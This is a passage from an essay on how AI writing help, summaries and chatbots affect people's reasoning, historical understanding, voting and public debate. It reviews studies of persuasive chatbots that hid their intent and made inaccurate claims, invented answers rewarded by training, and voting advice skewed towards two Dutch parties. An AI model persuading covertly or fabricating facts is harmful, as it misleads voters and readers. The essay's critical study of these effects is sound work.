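A second test avoided that problem by using 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after feedback from an expert, and Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to three AI models. The students made small changes that varied in direction, while the models made larger changes that all moved the essays towards a kind that no student had written. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could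 change the meaning. One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. In the corrected version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but the conclusion was still that America was not ready.

AI made Röttger's writers seem more extreme and Abdulhai's more neutral. This is probably because Röttger's models were always given the writer's position, while someone who asks for an essay on an open question may not state one. A voter who tells the chatbot she supports Measure C should check that the letter doesn't overstate her certainty. If she hasn't decided, the letter may not take a position.

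Letters are also less useful to readers when they are alike. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines an AI tool that tailored job applicants' cover letters. The tool helped weak writers most, which narrowed the gap between them and strong writers, so employers may learn less from a letter. A councillor with sixty polished letters about Measure C would likewise find it hard to tell which residents had thought about the pipes.

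### Speeches from a machine

In December 2022 the British MP Luke Evans read the House of Commons a speech on the state of the country. According to LBC, he had asked ChatGPT to write it in the style of Churchill. The speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Christmas Adjournment Debate* (2022), credits Churchill with a well-known line about success not being final, but historians have found no evidence that he said it. Another MP, Kevin Brennan, asked whether Evans or artificial intelligence had written the speech. Evans said that ChatGPT had, and that this was his point, since members might well have heard such a speech in the House anyway.

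Evans was giving a demonstration and disclosed it at once, but others have been less open. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* describes how researchers in Sweden and Scotland trained software to detect AI-written passages in motions. In Sweden, 9.4% of motions in the 2025–26 session had at least one AI-assisted paragraph, up from 1.7% three years earlier, and none disclosed it. When the researchers tried the software on motions from 2021, before chatbots that could write such passages were available, it raised only one false alarm. They found no significant difference between Swedish and British parliamentarians. In the US Congress, members and staff use AI to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and sort constituents' letters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

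Spotting AI use from a speaker's phrasing is much less reliable. PoliticsHome counted 601 uses of "I rise to speak", supposedly a ChatGPT giveaway, in about eight months at Westminster. The count for the same months was 227 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, when a general election interrupted Parliament. But the phrase was in use there long before chatbots.

Politicians have long used other people's words. In ancient Athens, Lysias made his living by writing speeches for litigants to deliver as their own. Good speechwriters know what their employer believes and argue with her over drafts, so she may understand the case better by the end. They also cost money, and AI gives similar help to a backbencher such as Mike Reader, who told PoliticsHome that he gets more than 500 emails a week. Using borrowed words is therefore a poor reason to criticise a speaker. A better reason is that she hasn't worked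 through the speech, which applies equally to a minister who reads out an official's text unprepared.

AI does make it easier to skip that work. Written questions from members of both Houses doubled in 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator Australia's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026). An MP who can produce a question in seconds has less reason to consider whether it is worth asking.

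Form letters are the closest precedent for the voter's AI letter. A campaign group writes the text and a supporter signs it without composing any of the argument. An official who receives 300 identical letters knows they are form letters and can treat them as a petition. But 300 AI letters look like the separate reasoning of 300 people, whether or not they are. If the official's office then uses AI to sort them, nobody may have either composed the argument or read it.

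The case for AI is strongest for a resident who knows exactly why she opposes Measure C but writes poor English. She has found and ordered her arguments, and wants help only with the wording. In Röttger's study, the odds that readers took a writer for a native speaker were about four times higher with AI, and in a further experiment readers trusted AI-assisted writers more. AI might therefore win her a hearing that prejudice would otherwise deny her. It can also make her writing sound less like her own, an effect reported in the 2024 paper *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. The greater danger is an error like the one in the self-driving essay, which she may be less able to catch. She could have a second chatbot translate the letter back into her own language, or ask a bilingual friend to read it.

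### Asking the writer

Someone judging a real letter, speech or essay can put the text aside and ask its author to defend the main argument aloud, then raise an objection the text doesn't mention. If a letter argues for a tax on landlords, for example, they might ask what happens to tenants if landlords pass it on. The author doesn't need to win the exchange or have a figure ready, but should see why the objection matters and be able to say whether it weakens the argument.

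The most revealing question to ask the voter is what would change her mind. If she has weighed the measure, she might answer that she would vote no if patching the old mains turned out cheaper over thirty years. If she got her reasons from the AI along with the letter, she may not know which of them her view depends on. A voter who objects on principle to taxing pensioners may fairly answer "nothing", but she should be able to name the principle.

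Like oral exams in schools, these checks can be unfair to people who are shy, stammer or are speaking a second language. Such people should be free to answer in their own language or in writing on the spot. Plenty of people who wrote every word themselves would do badly, so a poor answer doesn't prove that AI use is the cause.

A good answer shows that she has mastered this argument, but it doesn't show that she could build the next one alone. To test that, she can write a letter on a different local question a few weeks later, without help. She can then ask a friend to compare it with one she wrote before she used a chatbot, without telling the friend which is which. An editor can fix the new letter if it is only clumsier. But if the old letter dealt with the other side's best point and the new one doesn't, she needs practice in looking for objections.

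## Test for lost historical understanding

The voter's letter about Measure C will probably mention why the town capped its property tax in 1994, and she may have learned the reason from a chatbot. That reason may well be true, but historical understanding also includes weighing sources and seeing how the past led to the present, so a quiz on the facts could miss most of what she has lost or never had.

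### How historians read

*On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991) examined what skilled readers of history do. Eight historians and eight high school pupils thought aloud while reading eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution in April 1775. The pupils had strong grades and had each taken four years of history. Everyone also ranked the documents by how much they trusted them.

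One document was a school textbook passage in which a handful of "embattled farmers" block the road and stand their ground, and the English fire a volley that kills eight of them. The historians ranked it last, below an extract from a novel. Accounts from both sides contradict it, since neither side described the farmers blocking the road. The historians also noticed its wording, such as the quotation marks around "rebels". Darrel, a pupil with perfect grades, ranked the passage first because it was "just reporting the facts". None of the pupils remarked that the passage calls the colonists farmers, then "rebels", and finally patriots.

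A companion paper, Wineburg's *Historical Problem Solving* (1991), identifies three habits the historians shared. They asked who had made a document and why (sourcing), checked it against the others (corroboration), and placed it in its time (contextualisation).

Two historians used these habits to read another of the documents, a letter that Joseph Warren, a leader of the Massachusetts colonists, sent to Benjamin Franklin in London with eyewitness statements after the battle. Warren wrote that Britain was punishing Massachusetts for refusing "with her sister colonies" to submit to slavery. A historian who knew the period saw that Warren was also appealing to the other colonies to stand together. A medievalist, who could answer only a third of the questions on a short quiz about the Revolution, still saw that Warren was blaming the government while professing loyalty to the king.

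Historical skill and factual knowledge need separate tests, because the medievalist had the skill without the facts and Darrel knew many of the facts but lacked the skill. The study compared only eight professionals with eight teenagers, so it is better evidence of what the skill looks like than of how common it is.

### What an AI summary does for the reader

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot about Lexington. It answers that British troops on their way to seize military stores at Concord met a small group of militia, that nobody knows who fired first, and that eight colonists died. This is better history than the textbook's account, but the chatbot has done most of the historian's work where the pupil can't see it.

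| Habit | What a historian does with the documents | What the summary supplies | What the pupil doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Notices that Warren gathered the statements to win over readers in London and the colonies | A version that has already allowed for his bias, or failed to | That some of the evidence came through a politician with a case to make |
| Corroboration | Sets British accounts against American ones | "Nobody knows who fired first" | Which witnesses disagreed, and about what else |
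| Contextualisation | Notices that Warren greets his readers as "Friends and Fellow Subjects" | A sentence or two of background, often useful | That the colonists still professed loyalty to the king, if the summary just calls them Americans |

The pupil could ask the chatbot who says that nobody knows, and then read Warren's letter. Used this way, a chatbot is a good guide to the sources. But many people stop at the first answer. As much as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, though some of those searches, such as weather checks, didn't need one.

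The same thing can happen with the 1994 cap. If the chatbot tells the voter that the cap followed a scandal over council spending, the word "scandal" may come from an auditor's finding or from the leaflet of the cap's supporters. She would read this year's campaign differently depending on the source.

### Learning a new subject with AI

The two best studies of what people learn with AI reached opposite results. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a practical topic, such as growing vegetables, from an AI summary or an ordinary web search, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who learned from AI wrote shorter advice with fewer facts, Melumad explains in The Conversation. In one experiment, 1,501 other people who didn't know where the advice came from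 rated the AI group's advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to the library news site infoDOCKET (2025).

The gap remained when both groups saw identical facts, so it doesn't seem to be explained by the chatbot giving people less information. It also remained when Google supplied both the links and the AI summary, and when the summary came with links. Melumad and Yun conclude that people learn more deeply when they have to find, compare and combine sources themselves. Motivation might explain part of the gap. PsyPost notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so someone who had learned without effort had little reason to put effort into the advice.

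Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, give the fullest account of their trial with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. A randomly chosen group could use AI as well as other sources. Everyone then took a test without help, and came back about a week later for another test and an unaided essay.

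Students without AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. A week later, the group without AI scored 49.5%, and the advantage from AI was still 5.1 points. The AI group's second essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question. Total study time was about the same in both groups, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching.

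The result has some weak points. Students with AI were more likely to cheat on the first test, which could explain up to about a third of the gain on that test. The weakest quarter of students gained almost nothing. It is also uncertain whether explanations helped more than drafted text, because each group probably had fewer than forty students and the gap between them on the second test could be chance. Contractor and Reyes also warn that their students had a fixed time slot and little else to do, whereas many students in ordinary coursework use AI to finish sooner.

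The two studies' designs help explain their disagreement. Melumad and Yun compared an AI summary with a search, so the summary replaced the reading. Contractor and Reyes gave students AI in addition to an introductory text and the web, and rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets, so for many students AI supported the reading.

Neither experiment tested people on history. Contractor and Reyes's result probably applies to historical facts, such as the date of the cap and who proposed it, because remembering those resembles remembering how carbon capture works. Melumad and Yun's result is more relevant to work with sources, because the AI summary removed the step of comparing and combining them. But Melumad and Yun judged participants by their written advice, and nobody in either study had to decide whether to believe a witness.

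### AI accounts of a strike and a protest

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested what people learn about history from AI, though only from reading a finished account. In one study, people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. Some read a summary by ChatGPT and others read one adapted from an expert blog. A larger study of 1,912 people compared AI text with Wikipedia and also covered the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. In both studies, readers of the AI text answered more factual questions correctly (d = 0.48, close to a medium effect). The advantage held across incomes and levels of education, and whether or not readers knew that AI had written the text.

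Karell and colleagues suggest that the AI texts were easier to read, with shorter sentences. In the first study, they had also given ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers and told it to cover them, which favoured the AI. The second study was fairer because ChatGPT wrote questions that readers could answer from any of the versions, and the gap was the same size. Readers took the quiz straight after reading, so it shows that the texts were clear but not what readers remembered a month later.

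The quiz scores also stayed high when the researchers had ChatGPT slant the summaries towards liberal or conservative views, so a slanted text can teach facts well. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports how the summaries affected people's views in what appears to be the same experiment. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

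| Version read | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Conservative AI summary | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| AI summary with no slant requested | 3.57 |
| Liberal AI summary | 3.67 |

All the versions were factually accurate. The liberal summary moved readers of every political leaning, while the conservative one mainly moved conservatives. The AI summary with no requested slant moved the average by a tenth of a point. This was much smaller than the shift from slanted writing assistants, and too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately.

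The comparison also can't show which version is more accurate, because Wikipedia's editors choose what to emphasise too. GPT-4o, the model that wrote these summaries, dates from 2024, so a current chatbot may lean further, less or the other way. In AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, the researchers say the effects are "modest but could compound" for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. The compounding is a guess, because nobody in this experiment read more than two summaries.

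### How accurate the models are

Accuracy scores for older models are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. A current model will seldom get the date of the Battle of Lexington wrong, because so much has been written about it. Questions about a 1994 council scandal are harder if the only record is a few newspaper pages that nobody has put online.

A chatbot may answer a historical question even when the right answer is "nobody knows," as with the question of who fired the first shot at Lexington. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, describe OpenAI research that traces many invented answers to training in which "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

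Users can also ask for a false account. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a documented revisionist one, using 11 kinds of request. When the request explicitly asked for the revisionist version, every model's answers became much more revisionist, as scored by an AI system. A novelist might have good reason to make such a request, but the harm falls on people who later read the text without knowing that someone asked for a revisionist version.

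A teacher can check a chatbot on her own subject by asking it twenty questions whose answers she already knows, but that is a small sample. A chatbot that errs on 14% of such questions would still get all twenty right about 5% of the time. A perfect score also wouldn't rule out a slant, as the accurate but one-sided accounts of the Seattle strike show.

### Memory as more than storage

A critic could accept that the chatbot is accurate and still object to relying on it. In the founding essay of the American Enterprise Institute's council on AI ethics, Boyd contrasts two views of memory. In the first, memory stores data, forgetting is a storage error, and a better device fixes it. The second goes back to the fourth-century theologian Augustine, who held that we also use memory to interpret what we know and connect it to our experience, which gives us a sense of who we are. We need memory to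 understand the past and to plan well for the future.

Boyd then extends the argument to whole societies. He draws on Paul Connerton (*How Societies Remember*), who argued that individuals become full members of a society through shared remembering, for example in ceremonies, monuments and bodily habits. Boyd fears that people who leave their memory to machines may lose their shared history, and with it their hope for the future.

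People need to remember some history to interpret what they read, even if they can look up any fact. The "Google effect" is the tendency to put less into memory when we expect a computer to keep it. A voter who doesn't remember that something happened in 1994 won't think to ask a chatbot about it, and she may read a campaign leaflet that promises "trust" without connecting it to that year's scandal.

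The step from individuals to societies is weaker. Connerton's examples are things people do together, such as parades, and chatbots don't prevent those. Boyd would need evidence that people who get their history in private stop taking part in such events, and the essay offers none. Shared memory can also be wrong. The textbook passage about farmers standing their ground is the kind of story that unites a nation, and it was the passage the historians trusted least. A town can share a strong memory of 1994 that the council's accounts would correct.

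### Textbooks, weak skills and closed archives

Defenders of AI can point to that textbook too. Schoolbooks and state curricula have always chosen what to include, and the students protested in 1968 because theirs left out the history of people of colour. A pupil who doubts a chatbot's account can at least ask it for another side. The defenders are right that AI shouldn't be compared with an impartial history, since no school ever taught one. But a textbook has a named author, a publisher and a date, so a reader can ask what the author wanted. To source a chatbot's summary, which has no author in that sense, she has to find out which documents it draws on and how a company trained the model, and the company may not tell her.

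Source skills were also weak long before chatbots. In Wineburg's 1991 study, able pupils trusted the worst document. Cowgill and Waring (2017), in *Historical Thinking*, partly repeated the study with students and teachers. The main finding in an earlier version of their paper was that participants lacked the skills to analyse sources. A class that does badly today therefore proves nothing about AI unless it is compared with a similar class.

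Weak skills also make AI riskier to rely on. Schools often tell pupils to check a chatbot's answers critically. In Education Week (2024), Wineburg and Ziv compare this to telling learner drivers to be careful without teaching them to signal and check their blind spots. Pupils don't know much yet, so they will struggle to notice when an answer sounds wrong.

The strongest reply is that AI can transcribe old handwriting and translate documents that most people could never have read. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, describes HistoLens, a system Zeng built to analyse a record of political debates in China's Western Han dynasty. If the Measure C town had a German-language newspaper in the 1890s, a resident who doesn't know German could now read what it printed about the first water mains. She would be doing more history than before, because she would be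 working from a source instead of someone's account of it. She can't check the translation herself, but she can get a second translation from another system and ask a German speaker about any passage where the two differ.

The review also reports that large models agree with one another about historical interpretation more than human readers do. This agreement doesn't show that models could reduce subjective bias, because they can agree by sharing a mistake, and two historians who disagree about Warren's letter may both have noticed something real.

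### A test with documents

Wineburg's method can be used to test people without AI. A teacher or librarian could choose a local event that the group hasn't studied and put together five short documents: a campaign leaflet, the council minutes, a newspaper editorial, a passage from a later schoolbook and an AI summary. Each person ranks them by trustworthiness, gives reasons, and names one thing each author might have wanted to leave out. A short quiz on the facts, marked separately, shows whether someone knows the story but hasn't learned to question it.

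The tester also needs a comparison to isolate AI's effect. A few weeks before this test, half the group, chosen by lot, would study an earlier event through a chatbot and the other half through the documents. The marker, who shouldn't know which half a person was in, counts reasons that concern the author, the other documents or the date, but not reasons about style. Anyone who ranks the AI summary first should have to say what it is based on, and "it just gives the facts" is Darrel's answer.

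## Test for effects on voting, political knowledge and public debate

A town might still decide Measure C well even if many residents did badly on that test with documents. Their weaker skills would harm the decision only if they changed what people believed or did, and if nobody else, such as a reporter or a well-prepared neighbour, caught the resulting mistakes. The mistakes would also have to lean the same way, because opposite mistakes partly cancel out in a vote. A loss of skill measured in a laboratory is a reason to look for damage to democracy, but finding that damage takes different tests.

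### What would count as evidence

The most direct test would follow voters before a real vote on a ballot measure. Researchers would ask voters about their values, then randomly assign some to use a chatbot and others to use ordinary sources. Some weeks later, they would ask everyone to explain, without help, what the measure does and why they plan to vote as they do, and check whether each planned vote fits the person's stated values. Testing effects on public debate requires comparing whole towns, because one resident's silence at a hearing is weak evidence. Researchers could count how many people objected to a council's plan and how many of their objections the council had to answer. This comparison is hard to arrange now because chatbots reached almost every town at once.

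Users' own reports of what they learned are much weaker evidence. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) reports that people who tried a voting-advice chatbot mostly agreed that they understood politics better afterwards, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. Frequent chatbot users and people who liked AI reported the largest gains. They may have learned more, but people who like a tool might report gains even if they had learned nothing.

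### Chatbots compared with web search

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, directly compared chatbots with internet search. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 9% named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks. On a broader question, as many as 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

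For the trial, the researchers recruited 1,147 other people and asked how far they agreed with eight true and eight false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Everyone then researched two of these subjects, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amounts in both groups. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for the search engine users.

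The researchers conclude that the two methods work equally well, which slightly overstates their results. They had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible, but the plausible range ran from 0.09 in favour of search to 0.13 in favour of chatbots. The average gain from research was 0.26, so chatbot users could have learned about a third less than searchers, or half more. The results make a large loss of knowledge unlikely, at least immediately after the research, but the trial included no later test.

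Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports a similar result from two nationally representative US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google. These results seem to conflict with Melumad and Yun's finding that people who learned from AI summaries wrote thinner advice than people who searched. The difference may come from the tasks, since Luettgau's participants only had to recognise true statements, while Melumad and Yun's had to write something of their own.

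### What voters kept a week later

The experiment closest to the Measure C case took place in California before the November 2024 election. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 voters and assigned each of them one of three real ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or sentences for theft and drug crimes. Half received the state's official voter guide on screen, and the others received BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions using only that guide. Everyone could consult their source while taking a quiz.

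About a week later, 1,169 of them took another quiz without using either source and explained how they intended to vote. A language model scored the explanations, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of two human markers.

| Outcome | Official guide | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions right, with the source at hand | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions right, with the source at hand | 76% | 89% |
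| Looked up another ballot measure unprompted | 7% | 12% |
| Questions right a week later, without the source | 66% | 66% |
| Quality of reasons a week later (out of 10) | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Said they voted on the measure | 85% | 84% |

Chatbot users no longer had an advantage on the unaided test, but they hadn't fallen behind either, and the sample was large enough to make a gap of more than about four points in quiz scores unlikely. The difference in the quality of their reasons could be due to chance. Critics can say that the gain lasted only while people had the tool. Defenders can reply that most people may fill in a ballot with their phone beside them, so the aided score is the relevant one for voting. The unaided score matters more at a town meeting, where a neighbour may raise a point the voter hasn't looked up.

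In about a third of their messages to BallotBot, participants simply pasted in the quiz question, which suggests that they handed over more than the reading. BallotBot users were about half as likely as guide readers to be very sure of a wrong answer on the in-depth questions. Ash and colleagues treat this as better self-assessment, but BallotBot users also gave about half as many wrong answers, which could explain the whole difference.

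About one person in eight reopened their source during the week. Chatbot users who did so later scored higher on the quiz than those who didn't, and guide readers who did so gave better reasons for their votes. That would fit the idea that a chatbot teaches facts and a document teaches arguments. But people chose whether to go back, so those who did may have been keener from the start. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), which analysed political conversations with a chatbot in the US and India, likewise concludes that people's engagement and belief in their own abilities matter more than the explanations they receive.

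The experiment was too small to show whether chatbots change election results. BallotBot users were not significantly more likely to vote yes, but only 200 to 300 people reported their vote on each measure. That was too few to rule out a shift of 20 points on two of the three measures. A much smaller shift could have changed the result on the minimum wage measure, which lost by 49% to 51%.

### How far chatbots shift political views

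BallotBot was meant only to inform people, but chatbots can also argue for one side. This matters most for voters who no longer check what a chatbot tells them.

In the largest study so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, each instructed to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still held between 36% and 42% of the shift. The study appeared in *Science* that December (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political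 beliefs*, 2025).

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to the persuasive effect. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The claims also became less accurate. Overall, fact-checking rated 81% of claims accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to invent facts made it no more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims rather than the reason the models persuaded people.

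Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods produces a shift of 15.9 points, with 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. If the Measure C voter spent two minutes checking each claim, she would need about 45 minutes to check a conversation that might have taken nine. Someone in the habit Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender wouldn't try, and few other people would do it even if they meant to.

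Luettgau and colleagues seem to contradict this. In a further trial with 1,711 people, they instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing beliefs, and found that neither version changed beliefs more than the ordinary one did. But the persuasive chatbot argued for a side chosen at random, and the published analysis doesn't separate people the chatbot pushed towards a statement from those it pushed away, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

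### What persuasion means for people who don't check

Bengio and colleagues note that in experiments AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. As with the slanted writing assistants, the concern is persuasion that people don't recognise. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested chatbots that were told to hide that they were trying to persuade. Participants talked with them about real British petitions, while a comparison group discussed neutral subjects such as recycling. The study found that AI can get people to act as well as change their stated opinions.

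A short warning seems to make people somewhat more cautious about AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about housing policy or another political question. Some first read a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present evidence selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about half on the paper's main estimate, which averages percentage reductions across topics. In points, it reduced the average shift of about 8 by about 2, which is closer to a quarter. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection, and the warning didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

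This is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show whether people who read the warning checked the claims and dismissed the weak ones, or just discounted everything. Warnings made no difference to people who used those writing assistants, perhaps because a suggestion for finishing a sentence doesn't look enough like an argument to put people on guard.

Even large effects in a survey may not decide an election. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations when nobody is paying them. To reverse California's minimum wage vote, about 1.3% of those who voted on the measure would have had to switch from no to yes. If 8% of them had used chatbots for election information, the share of Americans Pew found doing so in 2026, roughly one in six of those users would have had to switch. Many separate conversations are unlikely to move that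 many people in the same direction unless one company's chatbot consistently favored one side. Far fewer switches could change the result of a town vote decided by 30 ballots.

### AI voting advice in real elections

A test before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025 suggested that chatbots can consistently favour the same parties. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting guides that match users' answers on policy questions to party positions. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) identifies the two as the far-right PVV, with 30%, and the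 left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with 25%.

*Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) describes a test in which chatbots mostly recommended the same two parties. They rarely named others, such as the Christian Democrats (CDA), even when the test voter's positions matched that party's perfectly. A Christian Democrat who followed a recommendation for one of those two would have voted for a party she disagreed with. If the test voters had been spread evenly over just ten parties, any two parties together should have come first about 20% of the time. The chatbots seem to have sorted voters into left and right and then named the most prominent party on that side.

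The authority said that nobody had biased the chatbots deliberately and that the problem came from how they work, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). It also objected that how they work is unclear and hard to verify. Users of a voting guide can see which of their answers matched which party, but a chatbot user who hasn't read the party programmes has no such record and no reason to suspect a mistake.

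Danish researchers found a milder version of the problem the following spring, when they gave several leading language models a newspaper's candidate test from the 2022 election. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl, who led the study, says that all the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties and share a general political bias, which the article places in the centre or to the left of it.

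Both tests examined chatbots, not voters, so they don't show how many people followed the advice. The Dutch election result gives no sign of a large effect. PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA both lost seats, while D66, which the chatbots barely suggested, nearly tripled its total. The tests also don't cover every use. Adam Johnson had ChatGPT compare candidates on criteria he chose, which is easier to check than a party recommendation. The Measure C voter is choosing between yes and no, so her chatbot can't overlook a small party, but it could still lean towards one answer for everyone who asks. If enough of the town followed its advice, that lean would matter more than the chatbot's average accuracy, as the Condorcet calculation shows.

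### A prime minister's second opinion

Politicians consult chatbots too. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he might ask what others had done, or whether the government should think the complete opposite.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that relying on AI for simple things could lead Kristersson to trust it too much on others. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said. His spokesman replied that Kristersson entered no sensitive information and treated the answers only as a rough guide.

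The defence is partly reasonable. Prime ministers have always taken advice, and asking for the opposite view is a good way to test one's own. A minister who asks for objections and then answers them reasons more than one who hears only from loyal staff. Dignum's objection is stronger on accountability. Parliament can question an adviser or find out who pays him, but it doesn't see what the prime minister asked a chatbot or what it told him.

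Kristersson's use would be harder to defend if he had stopped checking, which is easy to do. His deputy, Ebba Busch, used a quotation made up by ChatGPT in a speech and apologised that same month, according to the OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025). Nobody can test a prime minister without AI, but journalists and opposition members can ask him to defend his decisions aloud.

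### AI that helps groups reach agreement

The most hopeful experiments use AI to mediate between citizens instead of replacing them. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published tests of a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Members of small groups each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements intended to express the group's common ground, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward those with the broadest expected support. Members ranked these drafts and criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

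The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views moved closer together, and the successful statements incorporated the minority's objections. But members never spoke to one another, so the experiments don't show that anyone became better at persuading or listening to other people. The system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that was based on a mistake.

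Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues finding that AI summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives people's comments. They also distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people have already expressed from AI that writes the agreement itself, which risks replacing the deliberation. The Habermas Machine falls somewhere in between, because it writes the statement from the members' own words and they can reject it.

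Taiwan's use of Polis is a clearer case of discovering agreement. On Polis, an open-source website, people post short statements about an issue and vote to agree, disagree or pass on others' statements. They can't reply to one another, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support across the groups. In 2015 vTaiwan, a project run by volunteers and officials, used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Uber's supporters and opponents agreed that the government should use the dispute to make taxis improve their service, and the rules that followed drew on the discussion. By 2018 vTaiwan had considered 26 issues, and about 80% had led to some government action.

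That record is impressive, but the government wasn't obliged to follow the results, and no comparison group shows what it would have done anyway. The participants were volunteers, who probably cared more about politics than most people. Polis uses statistics to sort votes, and no chatbot wrote the statements, so its success is better evidence for a well-designed forum than for AI assistants.

Enríquez and colleagues want to combine the two. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members because they need trained facilitators and places to meet. AI could translate contributions, summarise thousands of them and ask questions that prompt people to think again, at little extra cost per participant. Some evidence supports the individual parts of this plan. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an assistant suggested politer or more understanding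 wording to people arguing about politics, who could accept, edit or ignore it. The conversations improved, and according to Enríquez and colleagues the participants' policy views didn't shift. In another experiment, by Enríquez, a chatbot that only asked people to explain their own arguments made extreme positions less common. Unlike Hackenburg's persuaders, it introduced no outside information.

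Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that such parts have worked in carefully designed settings but don't claim that whole systems already work reliably. They warn that citizens who let AI form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and a weaker capacity for independent reasoning. One of their sources for this is Gerlich's survey, which can't show that AI caused the weakness. They also argue, independently of that survey, that if AI produces a consensus without people deliberating, a town gets the agreement without the civic learning that makes it valuable, much as Mill feared would happen under a wise despot.

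A town could test for that learning. The Measure C council, for example, could open a Polis discussion a month before the vote. Half the residents who signed up, chosen by lot, would read AI summaries of it, and the others would read and vote on the statements themselves. Shortly before the election, each resident would write down, without help, the best argument against the way they planned to vote. If the summary readers did clearly worse, the summaries would have saved them time but left them with less of the understanding the discussion was meant to give them.

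## Choose safeguards that keep the skill

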